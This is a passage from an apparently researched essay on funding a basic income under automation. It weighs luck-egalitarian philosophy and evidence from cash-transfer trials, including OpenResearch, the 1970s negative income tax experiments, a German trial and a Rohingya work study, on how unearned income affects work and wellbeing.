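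Widerquist doubts that taxes on work are needed at all. He cites an estimate that about $2 trillion of the $5.9 trillion US national income in 1995 came directly or indirectly from real estate, and another that a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, would cost only $70 billion net. The real-estate figure is almost thirty times that cost, although a government could not simply collect all of it, because it includes interest and the value of living in one's own home.

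### What happens to the fund when jobs disappear

Automation can reduce the job rents in several ways.

| Situation | Jobs | Pay | Least people would accept | Total rents | Share for each of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 4 | 100 | 60 | 160 | 16 |
| Half the jobs disappear | 2 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 8 |
| Cheap machines hold down pay | 4 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| One job left, which people enjoy | 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 8 |
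| No jobs left | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The rents on the few remaining jobs could be large, especially if people came to want a job for its own sake. But a basic income funded by job rents would usually shrink as more people needed it, and under full automation it would be zero.

The money is still there when the jobs are gone. If machines do all four jobs for 30 each, the employer saves 70 on each, or 280 altogether, which is more than the 160 in the old fund. Competition might lead the employer to pass some of that on to customers through lower prices, and the owners would keep the rest. A government that had funded a basic income from job rents would need to tax that gain instead, and could then afford up to 28 for each person.

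Van Parijs could not automatically count the whole gain from automation as an external asset, because living people built the machines. He would have to separate the part they produced from the part that comes from land, inherited wealth or a lack of competition. But White's objection would be much weaker, because a machine, unlike a job, can yield an income without anyone having to work.

### Anderson's objections

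Anderson, who gave "luck egalitarianism" its name, is one of its fiercest critics. *What is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson, 1999) begins by asking whether recent defences of equality could be any more embarrassing if conservatives had secretly written them, and argues that luck egalitarians abandon some people and insult others.

Her best-known example of abandonment is an uninsured driver who negligently causes an accident. If people must bear the results of their gambles, an ambulance crew could justly leave him to die by the road. The student who trained as a translator in 2025 might face a milder version of this treatment, in which officials tell her that she was warned and leave her without an income.

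Carl Knight's *In defence of luck egalitarianism* (2005) replies that none of the philosophers Anderson criticises would go that far. Dworkin supports compulsory public insurance, partly because a decent society protects people from serious mistakes and partly because others would otherwise have to pay to treat the uninsured. Van Parijs's basic income would also keep most people out of destitution. These policies would protect the driver and the translator, but Knight himself says that in such cases luck egalitarianism gives way to urgent need. The minimum income then comes from a principle about need, and ideas about choice and luck apply only above it.

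Anderson also points to people who give up paid work to look after children or sick relatives. Because they chose to do this, a luck egalitarian might treat their low income like the surfer's. Knight accepts that earlier writers neglected this problem. He suggests that the government should pay carers more than the market does, because everyone benefits from what they do. This seems consistent with a concern for choice, though the government would have to decide which choices are valuable enough to subsidise.

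She argues that luck egalitarians insult people by offering help out of pity, because people have to claim it on the ground that they are inferior. Jonathan Wolff similarly argues that an unemployed person who wants benefits must prove that she can't find a job even when others find one easily, which amounts to proving that she is a failure. Knight answers that help for bad luck need not express pity, since the same thing could have happened to the helper. He compares the questions officials ask to an insurance company's demand that its customers tell the truth.

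Knight's answer works better for someone whose house burns down than for someone whose skills nobody wants. Automation should make the problem worse at first and then better. Under partial automation, a displaced translator would have to explain why she had not found other work when most people had. If 90 people in 100 had no job, officials could learn almost nothing about her from her unemployment, so they would have little reason to ask about it. An equal payment to everybody would avoid the questions, but Lazy would receive it too.

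Anderson instead proposes democratic equality, which aims to end oppression and let people live as equals, not to correct every difference that luck produces. Everyone would be guaranteed access to what they need as a human being, as a participant in the economy and as a citizen, including food, shelter, medical care, political rights, education, a fair return for work and recognition for what they produce. Knight objects that this guaranteed minimum is very low and that Anderson lets people inherit any amount of wealth once everyone has the minimum. If few people worked, her guarantees to workers would help hardly anyone, and a small number of families could own all the machines.

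Rawls worried that the rich could turn such wealth into political power. Knight thinks Anderson can't use this argument, because she requires only equal votes and formal rights. That seems too quick, since a city that depends on one family for all its food is hardly a community of equals, even if everyone has an equal vote. Anderson could object to that family's wealth because of the power it brings. But she would not object in this way to the dentist's $100,000, as long as the waiter had enough to live as the dentist's equal. A luck egalitarian would still object that the waiter never had the chance to buy the shares.

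## What people do with their time when given cash

Lazy and the Malibu surfer are invented characters, so it matters how many real people would behave like them. White's objection to a basic income assumes only that some people would take the money and contribute nothing, but many opponents predict that large numbers would stop contributing if they didn't have to earn a living. Since 1968, researchers have tested parts of this prediction by giving people cash and recording how much they worked afterwards. In the United States and Canada, most recipients with jobs kept working, but in the largest trials recipients usually worked less than similar people who received little or no money.

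### A thousand dollars a month for three years

The most detailed American trial is the OpenResearch study, which ran in parts of Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on its 3,000 participants, who were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. The study randomly assigned 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years and the other 2,000 to receive $50 a month. The payments were unconditional and did not fall if people earned more. Average household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

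The researchers used surveys, a phone app and the earnings records that employers file with the state. About 96% of participants still answered the main survey after two and a half years, which is unusually high. The January 2026 revision of the paper gives these results:

| Outcome | Comparison group | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 63% | 4.1 points lower |
| Hours worked a week | 30.3 | 1.3 lower |
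| Hours worked a week, participant and partner together | 40.7 | 2.5 lower |
| Own income a year, without the payments | About $33,500 | About $1,800 lower |
| Household income a year, without the payments | About $48,200 | About $3,200 lower |

Other measures of hours show slightly larger falls, and the researchers summarise the effect as one to two hours a week. For each dollar of cash received, households earned about 28 cents less.

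Recipients worked less than they would have without the money, but not less than before the payments began. As the economy recovered from the pandemic, employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, an earlier summary based on surveys.

The average fall of 1.3 hours a week came more from fewer recipients having jobs than from workers cutting their hours. In the surveys, people with jobs worked about 41 hours a week and 2.3 more recipients in 100 had no job, which accounts for 0.9 of the 1.3 hours. Many low-paid jobs don't let people choose their hours. Before the payments began, 44% of participants with jobs wanted to work either more or less than they did.

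The 2024 version of the paper reported smaller effects. Its abstract, still on OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper* page, reports that employment fell by 2.0 points and individual income by $1,500 a year. Mureithi's figure of 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week matches that version. The new employment figure of 4.1 points combines the surveys, which still show a fall of only 2.3 points, with employers' records, which show 6.6. Employers' records miss some freelance and gig work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into such work, so the survey figure may be too low.

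### Where the time went

Participants used the app to record whole days in 15-minute intervals. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and some on travel other than commuting. Time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work and self-improvement hardly changed. The cash also had little effect on who they spent time with, except that they may have spent a little less time with their boss.

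These averages include very different people. OpenResearch describes a father, Nathan, who cut his 50-hour week in half to go fishing and fix cars with his four-year-old son. Another recipient, Shawn, had been working 72 hours a week and took a break, mostly to play a game. Even White might count Nathan's time with his son as a contribution. But if many recipients had done the same, time spent on childcare would have risen in the diaries, and it did not.

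Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement across 35 measures of job quality among people given cash, although supporters of such payments often hope that people will use the security to find better jobs. Recipients earned an average of 13 cents an hour less than the comparison group, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more likely to look for work but applied for fewer jobs, and their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the usual 7.8. They were more interested in starting a business but not clearly more likely to start one. The payments had no significant effect on education, though younger recipients may have studied a little more.

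The payments raised recipients' reported spending by $284 a month, probably an underestimate because people forget purchases in surveys. Recipients saved little. They were also 4 percentage points more likely to report a disability, perhaps because they saw doctors more often, but this gap was no longer clear by the last survey.

Recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group in the first year. By the second year, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and by the end of the trial it had disappeared. Mental health and stress followed the same pattern, which a twelve-month trial would have missed.

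Vivalt and colleagues conclude that as people's incomes rise, they increasingly value extra free time over extra spending, "at least given the kind of work available" to them. That condition matters because participants without a university degree appear to have cut back on work more than graduates, who may have had jobs they liked better. The comparison is exploratory, but it's a reason not to assume that people who give up a warehouse shift dislike contributing.

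### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1980, governments in the United States and Canada ran experiments to test a negative income tax. A household receives a guaranteed minimum, and the government withdraws part of it as the household earns. For example, with a $20,000 guarantee and a 50% withdrawal rate, a couple with no earnings receives $20,000. If they earn $10,000, the payment falls to $15,000 and they have $25,000 in total. The payment stops when their earnings reach $40,000.

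The couple has two reasons to work less. They have more money to begin with, and each extra dollar they earn raises their income by only 50 cents. OpenResearch's recipients had only the first reason, because their payments stayed the same whatever they earned.

For decades, economists thought that the North American income maintenance experiments had reduced work only slightly, except in Seattle and Denver. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, re-examined the results for two-parent families and found much larger effects. Dolan (2026), in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments*, reports that the paper appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2026.

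| Experiment | Women's employment | Women's hours | Men's employment | Men's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manitoba | 17% lower | 26% lower (144 a year) | 5% lower | 8% lower (123 a year) |
| Denver | 22% lower | 21% lower (101 a year) | 6% lower | 10% lower (173 a year) |
| New Jersey, including a Pennsylvania site | 32% lower | 36% lower (86 a year) | No clear change | No clear change |

The percentage cuts in women's working hours look large partly because few of them had paid jobs at the time. In New Jersey, women's 36% cut came to 86 hours a year, or less than two hours a week. Men in Denver cut their hours by only 10%, but that was 173 hours a year, far more than women there cut.

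Earlier researchers had missed much of this because of the data they used. In New Jersey, they analysed only the middle two years of the experiment and only about half the families, leaving out couples who separated or missed too many interviews. The Manitoba experiment ended without money for analysis, and many of its records stayed on paper. The only published study of its effects on husbands and wives mixed married men with single men, and nobody has been able to reproduce its results. Riddell and Riddell collected the missing records from an archive, which increased the sample of couples by 65%, to 821.

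The analysis excludes the experiments in Seattle and Gary, Indiana, because the families assigned to receive payments differed from the comparison families before the payments began. In Seattle, for example, all the comparison families joined in December 1970, but half of the families assigned to receive payments joined between August and October 1971, after job losses at Boeing had pushed local unemployment to about 14%. Comparing the two groups would therefore partly measure the effect of the aerospace slump.

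The best-known finding about marriage was that the payments in Seattle and Denver increased divorce, and it helped turn Congress against the policy. But when Riddell and Riddell separated the two cities, only Seattle showed a clear increase, of 7 points. In Denver, the estimate was 1.5 points and could easily have been due to chance, and in Manitoba it was close to zero.

Families in Manitoba also seem to have got along better. About 73% of women offered the payments were satisfied with their husbands' help at home, compared with 57% in the comparison group. Satisfaction with the marriage was 12 points higher among women and 7 points higher among men. Women also went to church more often, which the researchers use as a rough measure of social life. People there attached less stigma to the payments than to ordinary welfare. These answers date from about two years into the experiment. At the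 same point in OpenResearch's study, recipients had lost their gains in wellbeing, but the two studies' samples and questions differ too much to tell why the results differed.

These results can't be applied directly to couples today. Women's decisions about paid work now depend much less on pay and household income than they did in the 1970s, and childcare is easier to find. About two thirds of the families in Manitoba and Denver had a child below school age. Some mothers who left jobs may have cared for their children instead, so the fall in paid hours may overstate the fall in what they contributed.

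### A hundred small pilots and four large ones

American cities and charities have run many trials of guaranteed income. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Their review, for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, found only 30 that both chose recipients at random and published results on employment. In these, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the four largest, which included OpenResearch's, they lowered it by 3.2 percentage points.

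The larger trials are better evidence. Half of the 30 trials paid 151 people or fewer. If a trial pays 150 people and compares them with 150 others, and about half of each group would have a job anyway, its estimate of the effect on employment has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. It could easily miss an effect the size of OpenResearch's or show one in the wrong direction. The results of the 30 trials do vary that much, from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.

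The trials also lost touch with 37% of their participants on average. If people who found work were more willing to answer surveys when they were also receiving cash, the results would show a rise in employment that never happened. A large sample does not prevent this bias. The largest trial, in Los Angeles, paid 3,202 people but lost 55% of its original sample.

Corinth and Mayhew also summarise evidence from lottery winners, who are a useful comparison because they keep their money and a large prize can replace a salary for life. One study of American winners found that they earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, nearly twice the figure for OpenResearch's households. Swedish winners cut back less. But people who play the lottery are not typical, and researchers usually have to assume how quickly winners spend their prizes. If winners spend faster than assumed, the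 effect of each dollar they spend is smaller than estimated.

Alaska's dividend goes to everyone and has no end date, which makes it more like a UBI than any of the trials. One study found that it had no effect on how much people worked. Another found that people worked modestly less, equivalent to a drop of at most about 1.8% for a 10% rise in income. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, so it removes very little of anyone's need to earn. When a whole state receives money, people spend it in local shops and restaurants, which may then hire more staff. This hiring could hide a drop in work among some recipients. Payments from casino profits to members of the Eastern Cherokee had no measurable effect on whether parents worked.

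### Why cash can increase work

In poorer countries, cash seems to make people work more. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. The payments increased the share of people who worked, and household income rose too. The estimated effect on hours worked was also positive, but too uncertain to rule out no change.

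A likely explanation is that very poor people lack the money they need to work as much as they would like. A woman who sews by hand may be unable to buy a sewing machine, and a man in a village may not have the bus fare to look for work in town. A cash payment can cover these expenses. It might also let a family buy goats, which would give them more work to do.

Some American campaigners make a similar argument about the cost of childcare and transport. Vivalt and colleagues asked about these obstacles and found that the payments did not significantly reduce them. A thousand dollars a month might still help someone repair a car and get to work, but that was not the usual result.

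### Size, length and withdrawal

Poverty accounts for part of the difference between these results. In OpenResearch's trial, people above the poverty line appear to have cut back on work more than those below it, and lottery studies also find larger cuts among people with higher incomes. Together with the evidence from poorer countries, this suggests that people first use extra money to meet urgent needs and take more of it as free time once they are better off. If so, trials among poor Americans may underestimate how much less people would work in a much richer, automated economy.

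The size of a payment should also matter. A household that cuts its earnings by 28 cents for each dollar it receives would earn $450 less with Alaska's 2019 dividend and $8,400 less with $30,000 a year. This assumes the response stays proportional, which nobody has tested for payments that large. Corinth and Mayhew found no sign across the 30 randomised pilots that payments larger relative to income had larger effects, but most of those pilots were too small to show such a pattern.

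Withdrawal rates probably explain some of the large cuts in work in the 1970s, since families lost part of their payment whenever they earned more. A payment can encourage work if people receive it only when they have a job. Vivalt and colleagues describe Paycheck Plus, which gave low-paid workers without dependent children a larger tax credit. In New York, it raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points in its second and third years.

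Finally, people need time to adjust. A recipient may finish a contract or wait for a child to change schools before leaving a job. The effects in OpenResearch's trial grew after the first year, while a nine-month programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, had almost no effect on employment. But the length of a trial can't fully explain the difference, since a three-year German trial also found almost no effect on employment.

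### Temporary payments in a working economy

Corinth and Mayhew write that Sam Altman argued in 2016 for small trials of guaranteed income, because technology might later make a basic income necessary for everyone. He later helped fund OpenResearch's study. Economists have learned a lot from it about giving people cash, but less about a future in which technology has made a basic income necessary.

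The recipients still had to earn a living. An income of $12,000 a year is below the American poverty line even for one person, and most participants lived with others. The trial therefore shows what people do when they need to earn somewhat less, but not how they would live if they didn't need to earn at all. Winners of very large lottery prizes are closer to that situation, but they are a small and unusual group.

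The payments were also temporary. That discourages people from giving up a job, but it may encourage some to take a break they had planned for later, because a break costs them least while the payments last. In standard economic theory, people who expect three years of payments should save about 90% of the money and spend only about $95 a month more, so their work should hardly change. OpenResearch's participants instead seem to have used nearly all of the money as it arrived. A permanent payment might therefore change their behaviour less than the theory predicts. Denver's experiment included a small 20-year plan that could have helped answer this question, but the organisers abandoned it.

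In cash trials, nearly everyone around the recipients kept working. A recipient who leaves her job has Tuesday afternoon free while her friends are at work. If most people had free time, giving up work would be less lonely, and relatives might stop asking when she was going to find another job. A permanent payment to everyone could change these expectations over many years, but a trial that pays one person in a neighbourhood can't reproduce that change or show what would happen to wages. If millions of people worked less, employers might have to pay more, as Widerquist argues, or they might buy machines instead.

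The most serious difficulty in applying these trials to widespread automation is that jobs were available when they were run. A trial compares how much work people choose to do, but under near-full automation most people would not have that choice. If an economist repeated the study in a city with almost no paid work, she would find that the payments had almost no effect on employment, because hardly anyone had a job to leave. She couldn't tell from this result whether people in the city were eager to contribute or were free riders.

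### How much others lose

For today's economy, the evidence supports White's factual claim but not the stronger prediction. Some people do stop working when they receive cash, but the number is modest at the payment levels researchers have tried. Participants gave many reasons for not working, including illness, study and childcare, so not all of those who stopped are like the surfer.

The loss to others is also smaller than the fall in earnings suggests. If a recipient in a competitive market works less and earns $1,800 less, her employer loses roughly that much output but no longer has to pay her for it. She bears most of the loss herself, and other people lose mainly the tax she would have paid. Vivalt and colleagues estimate the lost tax at about 4 cents for each dollar given. Taxpayers would still have to fund the transfers, and an opponent may object to that even if nobody works less.

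OpenResearch's payments led about four people in 100 to stop working. In the earlier example of a community of 100 adults, that would add about an hour and a half to everyone else's 35-hour week, but only five minutes to a two-hour week.

The small model of output and wages gives a similar result. If everyone works 5% less, output falls by about 3% when labour has a weight of 0.6, as it did before automation in that example, but by only about 0.5% when the weight is 0.1. People would gain the same amount of free time in both cases, but society would lose about a sixth as much output in the second.

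More leisure therefore harms others only if they needed the work. Otherwise it's a benefit people can get from better machines, like cheaper food. Economists often treat a fall in working hours as a drawback of cash payments, and it is one for a hospital that is short of nurses. But in an office whose software could already do the work, the main change is that a worker has more free time.

The effect of people working less depends on which hours disappear, as well as how many. Total output might hardly change if 4% of all workers left their jobs, but patients would suffer if most of those workers were night nurses. Under near-full automation, the few remaining human jobs could include some essential ones. A government could raise the pay for those jobs, as in the city that needed people to clear its sewers, without making everyone else's income depend on work that machines could do.

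## Whether money can replace what work gives people

A worker whose job disappears gains free time, and a guaranteed income could keep her out of poverty. Many people think she would still be worse off. Amodei ranks meaning and purpose above money, and Anthropic's policy proposals refer to the dignity of work. Some defenders of earned income go further and argue that work is good for the people who do it, so a society harms people if it pays them without asking them to work.

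### From a benefit to a condition

If jobs give people something besides pay, a government has a reason to make sure that people can get jobs, or something else that does as much for them. It doesn't follow that people without jobs should have no income. Singing in a choir is good for many people, which is a reason for a town to provide a rehearsal room, but it would be odd to cut off the rent money of residents who don't sing.

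*Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, argues that a work requirement can't help people because it only takes options away. Someone who would be better off in a job can take one without it. This assumes that people choose what is best for them. A defender of earned income might reply that people need a push, because many who would be happier working would stay at home if someone else paid the rent. But most recipients in the North American cash trials who had jobs kept them, so few people seem to need the push. A work requirement also depends on there being jobs, so under near-full automation it would leave most people without work or income.

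The benefit might instead lie in earning itself. A father may be proud that his wages feed his children, and he could hardly feel the same pride if a public cheque would have fed them anyway. This argument links the benefit of work to pay, but it supports only the weaker version of the claim that income should be earned. If everyone received a basic payment and his wages bought the family a better home, he would still have something to be proud of.

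### Jahoda's five functions

The best-known account of what jobs provide besides money comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda. In the early 1930s, she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile mill, had closed. Susskind (2023) recounts in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* that by 1932 three quarters of the families had nobody in work. People borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political parties, although they had more time for both, and unemployed men walked more slowly.

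Jahoda later listed five "latent functions" of employment, meaning benefits that nobody designs jobs to provide:

- Time structure: a job divides up the day and the week. People who have lived by timetables since kindergarten may find it hard to make their own.
- Social contact: workers regularly meet people outside their family.
- Collective purpose: workers feel useful to others and part of something larger than themselves.
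- Status: other people respect almost any job more than unemployment.
- Activity: a job sets goals that get people moving. Jahoda thought people tend to be idle without such goals.

She regarded all five as psychological needs, and thought that hobbies or volunteering could seldom meet them as fully as a job does.

Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* by combining 106 studies, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. They report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread that makes results from different questionnaires comparable. A difference of 0.2 SD is usually called small and 0.5 medium. Employed people scored higher than unemployed people on all five functions, by 0.94 SD for status, 0.59 for time structure, 0.51 for activity, 0.45 for collective purpose and 0.39 for social contact.

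If jobs are the main source of these benefits, other people without jobs should lack them too, and retired people do. They scored 0.70 SD below employed people overall, mainly because they had less social contact and activity. In a direct comparison, they scored only 0.17 SD higher than unemployed people. Retired people are relevant to an automated economy because most have an income, no job and friends in the same position. But they are also older and more often ill, which would reduce their contact and activity even if they had jobs.

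Students were only 0.18 SD behind employed people, and the gap for homemakers was small enough to be due to chance. Paul and colleagues suggest that both groups still benefit indirectly from employment, because education resembles work and many parents at home are on leave from a job. That may be part of the explanation, but caring for a baby also gives a parent a timetable and a strong sense of being needed, and both parenting and schooling will continue after automation.

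All five functions and a better financial situation were associated with better mental health. Financial situation had the strongest association of the six when the others were held constant. Together, the six accounted for 19% of the variation in mental health between people. These correlations can't show how much of the difference is due to jobs. Depression, for example, may cause a person both to lose her job and to see fewer people.

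### The goods of work

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog, writing as philosophers of justice, identify four goods that people seek in work besides pay: becoming good at something (excellence), contributing to society, doing things with others on fairly equal terms (community), and social recognition. A job can provide some of these without the rest. In their example, a lonely gravedigger does something society needs, but she has no colleagues, wins no recognition and doesn't feel that she excels at anything.

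People can't buy these goods, and most want at least some of them. Most people also have to spend much of their waking life at work, which leaves them little time to find the goods elsewhere. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that justice requires a fair distribution of opportunities to enjoy them at work.

This conclusion depends on people having to work. Gheaus and Herzog accept that a basic income would greatly weaken the case for providing these goods through jobs, since people could afford to leave the labour market and look for them elsewhere. Automation combined with a decent income for everyone would have the same effect. Their argument, which starts from a complaint about how much of people's lives paid work takes up, is therefore a poor defence of earned income.

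Free time would not replace all four goods equally well. A retired carpenter can improve her skills at home and join a workshop for company. Making a contribution is harder, because somebody has to need what she makes. *Good Work*, a reply to Gheaus and Herzog, argues that in most cases people will want work, and the self-realisation it offers, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If that is right, contribution is both the most important good of work and the one that capable machines threaten most. People could still contribute by caring for those who want a human carer, but perhaps not everyone could.

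Many present jobs don't give people a sense of meaning. Susskind cites surveys in which almost 40% of people in the UK think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world, and almost 70% of American workers are not engaged in their jobs. When another survey asked adults in 17 rich countries what gave their lives meaning, 25% mentioned their occupation. He therefore separates the problem of how a society without enough work would give people an income from the problem of how they would find meaning. A UBI deals with the first and leaves people to solve the second for themselves, while a job guarantee tries to solve both.

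### Cash on top of a job in Germany

A German experiment tested how a large regular payment affects people's wellbeing. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than two million people applied. The researchers chose people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had a net income of 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month, excluding anyone who received benefits for long-term unemployment. They sorted participants into groups with similar backgrounds and wellbeing, then chose 107 at random to receive 1,200 euros a month, tax-free, from spring 2021 to spring 2024. Another 1,580 people received only small fees for answering surveys. Mein Grundeinkommen, a charity that campaigns for basic income, paid for the trial.

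The payments raised recipients' incomes by 46% to 110%. The table shows how much more recipients' answers improved than the comparison group's, averaged over the three years.

| Outcome | Effect in SD |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.306 |
| Purpose in life | 0.250 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.426 |
| Combined index of these three | 0.379 |
| Satisfaction with income | 0.551 |
| Satisfaction with health | 0.291 |
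| Satisfaction with sleep | 0.290 |
| Satisfaction with leisure | 0.245 |
| Satisfaction with work | 0.143 (could be due to chance) |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.125 (could be due to chance) |

Satisfaction with work was clearly higher in the second half of the trial, by about 0.24 standard deviations. The extra satisfaction with income roughly halved over the three years, perhaps because recipients got used to the money, but the other gains mostly held steady.

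The gains also outlasted the payments. On the combined index, recipients were still 0.331 SD ahead six months after the last payment and 0.362 SD ahead after 18 months, an average of about 91% of the original effect. But some of the lasting benefit may have come from savings. Recipients had saved about 450 euros a month more than the comparison group, or about 16,000 euros over three years.

Recipients also gave away 7 to 8% of the money, travelled more, and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. They may have slept longer too, though that result depends on the method of comparison. Their sense of control over their lives rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Bohmann and colleagues think these changes explain the improvement in wellbeing, but the improvement could also have caused the changes, since people who feel better may see their friends more.

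About 94% of participants in the basic income trial worked for pay at the start, for an average of 37 to 38 hours a week. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether recipients had a job. There was a small shift towards part-time work, which could have been due to chance, and slightly more recipients enrolled in training or education. The trial therefore shows what money does for people who also have a job, but not whether it makes up for losing one.

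The result for purpose in life matters most to the argument about meaning, but it is the least secure of the three main results. Recipients' sense of purpose rose by 0.116 SD while the comparison group's fell by 0.134 SD, so more than half of the gap came from the decline among people who got no money. Some of them may have been disappointed not to get it, though Bohmann and colleagues doubt that disappointment explains their results as a whole, because the comparison group's mental health hardly changed. With 107 recipients, the plausible range for the effect is about 0.08 to 0.42 SD. Recipients also started with a slightly lower sense of purpose, and without adjusting for that, the effect is only weakly significant. Still, there is no sign in the data that three years of unearned income made people's lives feel emptier.

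All these measures are self-reported, and some recipients may have wanted to make basic income look good. If so, they would probably also have reported more support for the policy than the comparison group did, but they didn't.

### Why American recipients did not feel better for long

OpenResearch's payments in the United States were similar in size and length, but recipients' gains in wellbeing faded after the first year. The American recipients were poorer, so one might have expected the money to help them more.

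Bohmann and colleagues' main explanation is who controlled the money. The American payment of $1,000 went to households averaging three people, or about $333 each, while every German recipient lived alone at the start and could spend all 1,200 euros as they liked. A mother who spends the money on her children's shoes and the electricity bill can't also use it to visit friends or take a holiday. This explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing Americans who lived alone with those in larger households.

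They also point to Germany's nearly universal health insurance and stronger protection at work, which meant recipients there needed less of the money for emergencies. About a fifth of the American sample were single mothers, and far fewer of the Americans than the Germans had a job when the trial began.

Another suggestion, that the Americans lost some of the benefits of employment because they worked less, can't explain much. About four more American recipients in 100 were without a job. If the cash would otherwise have improved everyone's mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, those four would each have had to get worse by more than seven standard deviations to cancel out the gain, which is larger than any plausible effect of leaving a job.

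The German participants may also have been unusual. They had answered a public call for a basic income trial, and many probably already had ideas about what they would do with the money. The German trial had few recipients, so the size of its effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the countries.

Studies of lottery winners are another reason to treat the German figures with caution. Bohmann and colleagues cite Swedish research in which large prizes didn't improve mental health and raised long-term life satisfaction by only 0.034 SD for every $100,000. The German recipients got 43,200 euros each, and their life satisfaction was still up by nearly 0.3 SD or more 18 months after the last payment. Per euro, that is roughly twenty times the Swedish effect. The researchers argue that monthly payments may be easier to live on than a lump sum that the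 winner has to manage, but the gap is so wide that the German estimate may also be too high. Other lottery studies have found mixed results for both mental health and life satisfaction.

In a trial in 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month and let them keep it if they found work. According to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, the effects on employment were modest. The money didn't give anyone enough to live comfortably without a job, and it largely replaced unemployment benefits of about the same amount, so the trial mainly tested what happens when people no longer lose benefits by taking a job.

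### Work and equal cash in a refugee camp

To separate the effect of a job from the effect of its pay, researchers need to give one group work and another the same money without it. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that did this with 745 refugees in Bangladesh. They were Rohingya, an ethnic group from Myanmar, many of whom fled ethnic cleansing there in 2017. Bangladesh doesn't allow them to take formal jobs. When the study began, 11% of the participants had worked in the previous month, and 78% showed signs of depression on a standard questionnaire.

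The researchers randomly assigned participants, by neighbourhood, to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group received 50 taka a week (about 60 cents) for answering a short survey. A second received 450 taka a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume in a week. The third was offered a job that paid an average of 450 taka a week, and everyone accepted. About three days a week, they walked around their part of the camp four times and used tally marks on picture sheets to record what 15 neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organisations needed better information about how refugees spent their time.

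Work improved an index of psychological and social wellbeing by 0.21 units, while cash improved it by 0.06, which could have been due to chance. The index combines seven standardised measures, so its units are not quite standard deviations. Workers were 10 percentage points less likely than the first group to show signs of depression. They also felt ill on fewer days and did better in memory and arithmetic tests, although the job required neither skill.

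The next table compares workers and cash recipients with the people who received only 50 taka. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Outcome | Men, work | Men, cash | Women, work | Women, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing index | 0.233 | 0.045 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| Symptoms of depression | 0.276 | −0.031 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Sense of one's value to the family | 0.121 | −0.084 | 0.091 | 0.080 |

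Among men, work was clearly better than cash on all three measures. Women gained from both, and neither was clearly better. Men in this community are traditionally the breadwinners, so they may have found it uncomfortable to receive money without a job. But only 223 women took part, and once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they made, the differences between men and women could have been due to chance.

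Cash raised refugees' life satisfaction by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for work, and the two effects are not statistically distinguishable. Cash did much less for depression and their sense of control.

At the end of the study, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week of work and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. They report that 66% were willing to give up cash to keep working for free. In the fuller breakdown, about 70% would work the week for nothing, and some 55% would do so even if they could instead earn 200 taka, about what the average refugee had saved, by answering a short survey. These choices are good evidence that the answers about wellbeing were sincere. They also count against the idea that work is good only because of the earnings, since most of these people wanted to work even without pay.

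The experiment gives only partial support to Jahoda's list. Workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day, so doing the work mattered, not just having a job. But giving some of them a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference to their wellbeing. Workers had only slightly more conversations, and people who had been most idle before didn't benefit more than others. The clearest evidence of a cause was that workers felt more valuable to their families. Hussam and colleagues didn't vary most of the features on Jahoda's list separately, so they can't rule any of them out.

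The researchers infer that working for an employer gives a task special value, because the participants could have organised a similar activity themselves and had not. They may be right, but the value may have come from believing that somebody needed the work, since a refugee who counted her neighbours on her own initiative would have had no aid organisation waiting for the results. People in a job guarantee under full automation might not have that belief, because they would know that a machine could do their work.

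### An income without a job

The German recipients had extra money and a job. The Rohingya cash group had no job, but they were very poor, couldn't move around freely and knew that the payments would stop after eight weeks. So neither experiment shows what it is like to live for years on a good income without work. Together they support the more limited conclusion that money can add a lot to the life of someone who already has a job, and that unemployed people can gain things from working that they wouldn't get from the same amount of money alone.

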